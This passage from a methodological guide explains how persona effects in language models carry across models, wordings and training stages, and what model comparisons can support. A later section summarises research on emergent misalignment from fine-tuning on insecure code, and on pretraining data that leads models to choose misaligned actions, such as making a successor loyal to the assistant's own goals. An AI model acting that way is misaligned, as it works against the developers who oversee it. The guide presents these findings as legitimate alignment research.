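Separate multipliers did better than unchanged effects in every model, and significantly better than a single multiplier in four. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attributes need to be measured again for a new wording. This is fair if a study needs precise effects for each attribute, but most of the old result still holds. With one multiplier, the old wording predicts the new one with a Q² of 0.70 to 0.82, against a median of 0.47 for predicting one model from another. The two tests use different target prompts, so the comparison is rough, but changing the model seems to reduce predictive accuracy much more than changing the wording does. In Qwen3, the pattern carried over well, but the overall strength of the effects changed so much that reusing the old sizes would have been a serious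 mistake.

Changing only the examples did less harm. A pattern fitted on two earlier templates improved on shared scaling in four of the six pairs. Changing the persona's country did even less harm. With 16 psychological and value attributes and five countries, a pattern fitted on one country improved predictions for another in all five models, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Refitting the pattern would have added at most about 0.2 points more. But all the prompts were in English, and the study did not compare the answers with those of people in the five countries.

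### Why similar patterns can predict badly

A high correlation between the old and new multipliers is not a substitute for testing on new questions. When both the wording and the examples changed, the correlations were 0.97 to 0.99, but they fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 after Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average multiplier from each set.

The high figures come from an uncentred correlation, which for two sets of multipliers a and b is

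Σab / √(Σa² · Σb²).

The uncentred correlation is close to 1 when most multipliers are positive and of similar size, even if the source and target differ in which attributes have the larger ones. In the invented example, the multipliers are 3, 2 and 1 in the source and 1.7, 2.8 and 1.5 in the target, and their uncentred correlation is 0.90. Both sets average 2. With that average subtracted, they become 1, 0 and −1 in the source and −0.3, 0.8 and −0.5 in the target, and their correlation is only 0.14. The 0.90 mostly reflects the shared average, which shared scaling already captures.

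Zhou and colleagues give a more extreme example with two attributes, whose multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9 in the source and 0.9 and 1.1 in the target. The uncentred correlation is 0.98 even though the order of the attributes is reversed. One-parameter reuse has about four times the squared error of shared scaling. Centring the correlation helps, but there is no cut-off above which reuse is safe, so even a centred correlation can't replace a test on new questions.

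### Longer personas and human answers

Many studies describe a persona with a full biography instead of a single line. Zhou and colleagues inserted one trait into a long synthetic profile, or replaced one of its fields, and measured the effect again. In the base checkpoints, an attribute kept 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. In the post-trained checkpoints for which they report the figure, it kept about 9 to 13%. In one base checkpoint, the error from running the model at a lower numerical precision was larger than the persona effect.

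The pattern of effects may change as well as their size. For traits inserted into profiles, refitting beat shared scaling by 12.7 points in Qwen2.5 and significantly in three other pairs. Because the effects are small, the points overstate the practical gain. In Qwen2.5, the typical error fell from 0.80 to 0.70 in log odds. When the edit replaced an existing field, refitting had no significant advantage in any pair. The experiment can't show whether the other details changed the trait's meaning or the length of the profile diluted the trait's effect. Either way, a researcher who plans to use biographies should not take effect sizes from one-line personas.

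A persona effect that carries over between models may still not match how people answer. Zhou and colleagues used US survey data to test what happens when a researcher picks whichever checkpoint responds more strongly to personas. In six of eight comparisons, that checkpoint matched human answers less well. The checkpoint with stronger responses was always the post-trained one, so the strong responses may not be the cause of the worse match. Scaling each checkpoint's log odds by one number, fitted to human answers, removed nearly all of the disadvantage.

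However, that correction can't change which of two groups gives an answer more often, and the models often got this wrong. On a separate set of questions, they correctly predicted the direction of the difference between human groups 57 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time. Several models could therefore agree on a direction and all be wrong.

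The study covers open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may differ in larger ones. The seven pairs are not independent, since two share a base checkpoint and three belong to the Qwen family. All the questions offer two options, so the study doesn't test open answers. A multiplier also always predicts zero when the source effect is zero, so a different kind of rule might transfer better.

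### A procedure with held-out questions

1. Decide in advance whether the claim is about direction, size or pattern. For size, also choose how close is close enough, such as effects within 25% of each other. Two effects can both be significantly above zero and still differ by a factor of three.

2. Divide the questions into a fitting set and a test set before running the target. Zhou and colleagues used about four-fifths for fitting. Keep every version of a question on the same side, including all its personas and wordings, or the test questions will not really be new.

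3. Measure the persona effects in the source and the target on the same questions, with the answer options in both orders. Measure the source on the test questions too. Only the target's answers to those questions stay out of the fitting.

4. For direction, count the attributes whose effects have the same sign in both, and say how many have intervals that exclude zero in both. An effect too small to measure in the target is neither a success nor a failure.

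5. For size and pattern, make four predictions for the target's test questions: no persona effect, the source's effects unchanged, the source's effects times one multiplier, and the source's effects times a separate multiplier for each attribute. Fit the multipliers only on the target's fitting questions, then compare the errors.

| Result on the test questions | What carried over |
|---|---|
| Unchanged effects predict well, and fitted multipliers add nothing | Direction, size and pattern |
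| One positive multiplier helps, and separate ones add nothing | Direction and pattern, but not size |
| Separate multipliers help further | Only part of the pattern, so each attribute needs measuring again |
| No prediction beats "no persona effect" | Nothing that helps to predict the target |

6. Match the number of multipliers to the data. With eight questions per attribute, free refitting did worse than one-parameter reuse in all 12 of the settings that Zhou and colleagues tested, and it usually needed 16 to 32 questions to overtake it. A good compromise is a penalty that pulls every multiplier towards a common value unless the data clearly support a difference. With 64 questions per attribute, penalised multipliers typically beat both kinds of reuse. Pulling them towards the source's pattern instead had no detectable advantage.

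7. Calculate intervals by resampling whole questions, since answers to the same question under different personas are not independent. Correct for the number of transfers as well. Among 42 transfers with no real benefit, an uncorrected 5% threshold would produce about two significant results by chance.

8. If reuse shows no significant benefit, report the largest benefit that the data still allow. An upper limit of half a point is good evidence that the source's pattern adds little, but an upper limit of ten points means that the test had too few questions to tell.

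## Which conclusions a comparison of models supports

Researchers who measure a persona effect in several models can draw five kinds of conclusion. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to support.

| Conclusion | Design it needs | Commonest way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A persona changes the answers of some model | Persona and control prompts in one model version, with several wordings and repeated runs | A poor control prompt or a single wording produced the change |
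| The change has the same direction in all the models tested | The same contrast within each model, with an interval for each effect | An average over models hides one that moved the other way |
| Model A scores higher than model B in a stated configuration | Both models on the same questions, with every setting published | The headline leaves out the configuration |
| Personas change model A more than model B in general | Many personas, topics and wordings, a defensible scale, and a test on new personas | One questionnaire stands in for everything personas can change |
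| A training method caused the difference | Models trained alike except for that method, ideally several of each | Researchers credit one method for a gap between companies that do many things differently |

These conclusions are ordered by how many rival explanations the design has to exclude, but a design that supports a harder conclusion doesn't always support the easier ones. A researcher can show that model A scores higher than model B as a nurse without running a control prompt, but then wouldn't know whether the persona had an effect. Comparing even a thousand models may not show that a training method caused a difference between them if nobody varied the method separately from everything else.

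The moral-questionnaire study by Costa and colleagues provides evidence for several of these conclusions, but much better evidence for some than for others.

### Robustness and susceptibility

Most of the study's 100 personas are a single line, such as "a retired principal of a Fresh Start school in England", and each of the 15 models rated every question ten times under each persona. For persona p and question q, let μ(p, q) be the average of the ten ratings and σ(p, q) their standard deviation. The two summary measures are

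robustness: R = 1 / [average of σ(p, q) over all personas and questions]

susceptibility: S = average over questions of the standard deviation of μ(p, q) across personas.

R is high when a model repeats its answer to an identical prompt. S is high when different personas give different answers.

R ranges from 3.27 in DeepSeek V3 to 107.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. R is 1 divided by the average standard deviation, so these values correspond to averages of 0.31 and 0.009 rating points. If nine runs out of ten give a 4 and the other gives a 5, the standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek V3's average would result if almost every question had one answer in ten that differed by a point, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's would result if about 3% of questions did.

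Taking the reciprocal exaggerates differences between very stable models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are almost 16 points apart on R (107.70 and 92.04), while DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 are less than one point apart (3.27 and 4.08). In rating points, however, the two Claude models differ by 0.002 and the two DeepSeek models by 0.061. Costa and colleagues also report that R varies far more between models than S does, and their argument depends on this comparison. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 152% for R and 13% for S, but the figure for R falls to about 75% when it is calculated from the standard deviations instead of their reciprocals.

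S ranges from 0.66 in GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sampling noise alone would produce an S of about 0.1 in DeepSeek V3 and much less in most other models, so personas clearly changed the moral ratings of all 15 models. But S can't show whether the direction of the change is the same across models, because a standard deviation has no sign. A traditionalist persona could raise respect for authority in one model and lower it in another, and both models could have an S of 0.75. Testing the direction requires each persona's average rating in each model, which the published data contain.

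### Which model do personas change more?

S supports only a partial ranking of how easily personas change each model. Gemini 2.5 Flash stands out, but 11 of the 15 models have values between 0.70 and 0.83, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05, so the order in the middle is mostly uncertain.

Even where the differences are clear, they can depend on the topic.

| Susceptibility | Harm and care | Loyalty | Purity | All 30 questions |
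|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.761 | 0.683 | 0.841 | 0.723 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.321 | 0.845 | 1.039 | 0.667 |

Neither GPT-4.1 Nano nor Llama 4 Scout is more susceptible to personas in general, even on one 30-item questionnaire. Personas spread GPT-4.1 Nano's ratings more than twice as widely as Llama's on harm, but they spread Llama's more widely on purity. If the errors are independent, the differences are about seven standard errors on harm and nearly three on purity. GPT-4.1 Nano has the higher overall score only because of the mix of topics. Without the questions on harm and fairness, Llama would score higher, at 0.89 to 0.76.

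A smaller problem is that the models' scores don't all come from the same personas. When a model never gave a valid rating for a question under a persona, Costa and colleagues removed that persona from that model's results only. Few such cases remained after retries, but some models needed far more retries than others. The program at first found no rating in 1,924 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies and in 4 of GPT-4.1's. Recalculating S with only the personas that every model completed would solve this problem.

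### From a family resemblance to a cause

Models from the same company have similar robustness. Family membership accounts for 96.3% of the variation in R (on a logarithmic scale), and model size shows no systematic effect, so Costa and colleagues infer that robustness probably comes mainly from post-training. Susceptibility varies little between models, shows no significant family pattern and depends only mildly on size. They therefore attribute it mainly to pre-training, the first phase, in which models learn from large, overlapping collections of text.

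The 96.3% is strong evidence that models from one company resemble each other, but not of why they do. They may share post-training methods, pre-training data, rules for filtering that data, a tokenizer, an architecture and the software that serves the model. Any of these could still explain the resemblance after model size is ruled out. The paper conjectures that the Claude models are stable because of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises its own answers against written principles. That is possible, but anything else that only Anthropic does would explain two stable Claude models equally well.

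Equal temperature settings are also a weaker control than they seem. Suppose the logit for a rating of 4 exceeds the logit for a rating of 3 by 0.2 in model A and by 0.4 in model B.

| Invented example, temperature 0.1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the logits | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Runs that give a 3 | 12% | 2% |
| Standard deviation of the rating | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Robustness | 3.1 | 7.5 |

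Model B seems more than twice as robust, but running it at a temperature of 0.2 would make the two models identical. At 0.1, R mostly reflects how often a model's two best answers are nearly tied and how large its logits are overall. The difference in stability is real for someone who runs the models at 0.1, but it is much harder to interpret as evidence about the stability of a model's moral judgement. Costa and colleagues used token probabilities to calculate both measures for five OpenAI models at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. The same calculation for every family would show whether the Claude models keep their lead, but providers would have to reveal the probabilities.

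The argument about susceptibility relies on a test that found no significant family effect. Family accounts for 53.9% of the variation in S (p = 0.137), while grouping the 15 models into six families at random would give an average of about 36%. Family could still matter, because the test is small and five of the six families contain only two models. By a rough calculation, if family truly accounted for half of the variation, a test of this size would miss the effect about half of the time.

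Low variation between models wouldn't identify pre-training as the cause either. It suggests that something the models share matters, but they share more than text from the internet. Many companies use similar post-training methods, and all the models in this study received the same 100 personas and six-point scale. Zhou and colleagues also give reason for doubt, because they found that post-training often enlarges persona effects, although they measured different effects in much smaller models.

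The study shows that these personas changed the moral ratings of all 15 models with this prompt at a temperature of 0.1. Under the same conditions, repeated answers were far more stable in the two Claude models than in the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models, and stability was similar within most model families. The study can't show which stage of training produced these results, because the experiment didn't vary training.

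### What further training can change

A follow-up, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), did vary training. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. The study compared three versions each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5: the original, one fine-tuned on code with security holes, and one fine-tuned on secure code with the same training procedure. It repeated the moral questionnaire with the same 100 personas.

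Training on insecure code raised susceptibility (S) by 37 to 112%, depending on the model. Each model's three versions shared the same pre-training, so pre-training can't be the only influence on S. This doesn't show that ordinary post-training has a similar effect. Part of the increase may also reflect cruder answers. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, which can push the personas' averages apart even if the model doesn't distinguish between them more finely. When Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models less aggressively on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, S rose by only 4 to 16%, and several of those increases were small relative to their standard errors.

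Robustness fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. Most of the loss therefore came with fine-tuning of either kind, and the insecure code accounts for an extra 15 percentage points. Without the secure-code version for comparison, a researcher would probably have blamed the harmful content for the whole loss.

These results support part of the original inference, because they show that training after pre-training can change robustness a great deal. They don't show that this training caused the gap between Claude and DeepSeek, which could have another cause.

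### Models that differ only in their pre-training data

To isolate the effect of pre-training, researchers have to train models from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters in *Alignment Pretraining*. They wanted to know whether pre-training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it more likely to behave like them.

All four models had the same architecture and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from ordinary web text. The researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of another model's text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems that made either harmful or responsible choices in high-stakes situations.

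The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from the questions based on articles, but not from those based on textbooks.

| Share of misaligned choices before post-training | Article questions | Textbook questions |
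|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% has few plausible explanations other than the added documents. The textbook questions are the more convincing test, because none of the added documents were written for them and the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. The documents about misaligned AI had a much weaker effect, which didn't extend to the textbook questions.

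Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical post-training. With a system prompt containing instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, while the model trained with the documents about aligned AI chose it on 9%. This difference is good evidence that pre-training data can affect how a model behaves after post-training.

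The design still has weaknesses. Each pre-training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so the researchers trained only one model of each kind. Their error bars cover variation across eight versions of the prompt but not across training runs. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points, but it could explain the one between 45% and 51%. Filtering also removed 9.3% of the pre-training data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents, so the filtered model differed in how much distinct text it saw as well as in the topics covered. The models are also small, and choosing between two written actions is very different from what an AI system does when it has tools.

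Tice and colleagues compared models under one persona, an AI assistant, so their experiment doesn't test susceptibility. But the four models are public, and giving them the 100 moral-questionnaire personas would directly test whether this difference in pre-training data changes S. To study both pre-training and post-training, a researcher could combine two sets of pre-training data with two post-training methods and compare the four resulting models.

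That combined design matters because the stages can interact. The model trained on the documents about misaligned AI made more misaligned choices on the article questions than the one trained on ordinary text before post-training, but fewer after both had identical post-training. When stages interact like this, the final behaviour can't be attributed to a single stage.

### Rankings that change with the system prompt

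A ranking of models is not a causal claim, but it can still depend on instructions left out of the headline result. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, tested three models with four system prompts, which they call scaffolds, on 15 medical, legal and technical requests. Twelve of the requests left out information the model needed. Two trained raters, who didn't know which system prompt had been used, scored the 180 transcripts for how well each reply helped the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions. The table shows the average scores for the 12 incomplete requests.

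| Verification score, from 0 to 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and ask for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user to check the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With the plain prompt, Llama scored highest. With the prompt to help the user check the answer, all 12 of Claude's replies received the top score, while GPT-4o's average was the same as with the plain prompt. Both rankings are valid, but each describes the three models under only one system prompt.

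The change in Claude is clear, but the other results in the table are less certain. The differences between Llama's four averages were not significant (p = 0.063). With only 12 transcripts per prompt, the experiment could have missed a change of about half a point in GPT-4o. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe GPT-4o as saturated, but 0.33 is near the bottom of the scale, so it had plenty of room to rise. They also set the temperature to 0 for GPT-4o and left the other two models at their defaults. That can't explain Claude's rise, since its settings were the same throughout, but it weakens the comparison between models.

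None of these prompts assigns a persona, but persona prompts usually share the system prompt with instructions like these. Adding another instruction may therefore change which model performs best in character. Gringras found that one scaffold moved two models' sycophancy scores in opposite directions, which suggests the same risk.

Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest limiting a claim to the model, scaffold and setting in which it was tested. For a persona study, that would mean replacing "Claude is better in character than Llama" with a claim readers can check, such as "Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Llama 4 Scout on these 200 questions, with this persona, this system prompt and these settings, according to these judges".

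One objection is that results tied to one set-up can't support the comparisons between companies that buyers and regulators want. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that researchers can agree on a fixed set of scaffolds and run every model in each. This is a good solution if the scaffolds are varied and researchers report the results for each one separately. With a single scaffold, the choice of scaffold could determine which model ranks first, as it would in their own test.

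### Models are not a random sample

A study of 15 models usually provides less evidence about language models in general than 15 models drawn independently at random would. Researchers usually test models that are popular, affordable and available through an API, and many of these are closely related.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture, so the errors of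 leading models from different companies are not independent.

Kim and colleagues studied factual errors, not persona effects. But in Zhou and colleagues' transfer tests, persona effects were easiest to predict between two models trained from the same base checkpoint, which suggests that related models also respond similarly to personas.

Correlated errors also affect rankings by judge models. When Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers as the answer key, they overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

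The loss of information from testing related models can be large. If a study has n models in families of m, and two models from the same family have results that correlate at ρ, the average over all of them is about as precise as one from

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

unrelated models. Twelve models in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth about 3.5. In the moral-questionnaire study, the correlation within families for robustness is about 0.95 on a logarithmic scale. Allowing for the families' unequal sizes, the 15 models are worth about five.

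Linguists have a similar problem with related languages. They often give each language family its own average in the analysis, but *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that this captures only part of the dependence, because some languages in a family are more closely related than others. The same is true of models, and it is harder to tell how models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

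Even a perfectly random sample of models can miss exceptions. If seven randomly chosen models all show a persona effect in the same direction, as many as 35% of the models in the population could lack it, at 95% confidence. With 15 models, the limit is 18%. The calculation assumes independent draws, so the uncertainty is greater for related models.

Conclusions can also depend on which models are compared. An earlier version of the moral-questionnaire study listed three GPT-5 models and no Llama models. It reported a mild family effect on susceptibility and a positive correlation between robustness and susceptibility, but the current version reports neither. Costa and colleagues also changed how they calculate both measures, so the choice of models may not fully explain the change in results.

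A researcher who wants to show that an effect is widespread should choose the models before seeing any results and favour more companies over more versions from one company. Repeating the analysis with each model family left out in turn shows whether the result depends on one family. The conclusion should still name the models tested, because no statistical analysis can make models chosen for convenience representative of all current language models, let alone future ones.

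### When only a comparison of models will do

Despite these problems, someone who has to choose a model for a known use needs to compare models, and results from within a single model can't replace that comparison. In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants a character that explains test results to patients, and it measures how often the replies are needlessly alarming.

| Invented example, alarming replies | Control | Persona | Persona effect |
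|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 12% | −18 points |
| Model B | 8% | 6% | −2 points |

The persona has a much larger effect on model A, but the hospital should prefer model B, whose replies alarm patients half as often. The hospital gets the model's baseline behavior as well as the persona's effect, so it should compare the raw scores with the persona. For this choice, the hospital doesn't need to know whether model B's advantage comes from its pre-training, its post-training or a filter in the provider's software. It also doesn't need to establish measurement invariance for a trait such as calmness, as long as it counts the replies that would alarm a patient.

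A buyer can also break the rule against changing the model and the prompt together. If the hospital would write a different prompt for each model in practice, it should test each model using that model's best prompt. In the scaffold test, that would mean comparing Claude's 2.00 with Llama's 1.25. This compares two complete systems, so the hospital can't attribute the difference to the models alone. It should put the same effort into both prompts, choose them on one set of questions and compare the systems on another. If it uses the same questions for both steps, the best of several prompts will look better than it is, partly through luck.

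Comparisons across models are also useful in research because they can suggest causes to test, even when they can't establish one. For example, a researcher who notices that the Claude models were unusually stable might test whether Constitutional AI makes persona answers more stable by training two copies of the same base model, one with the method and one without.
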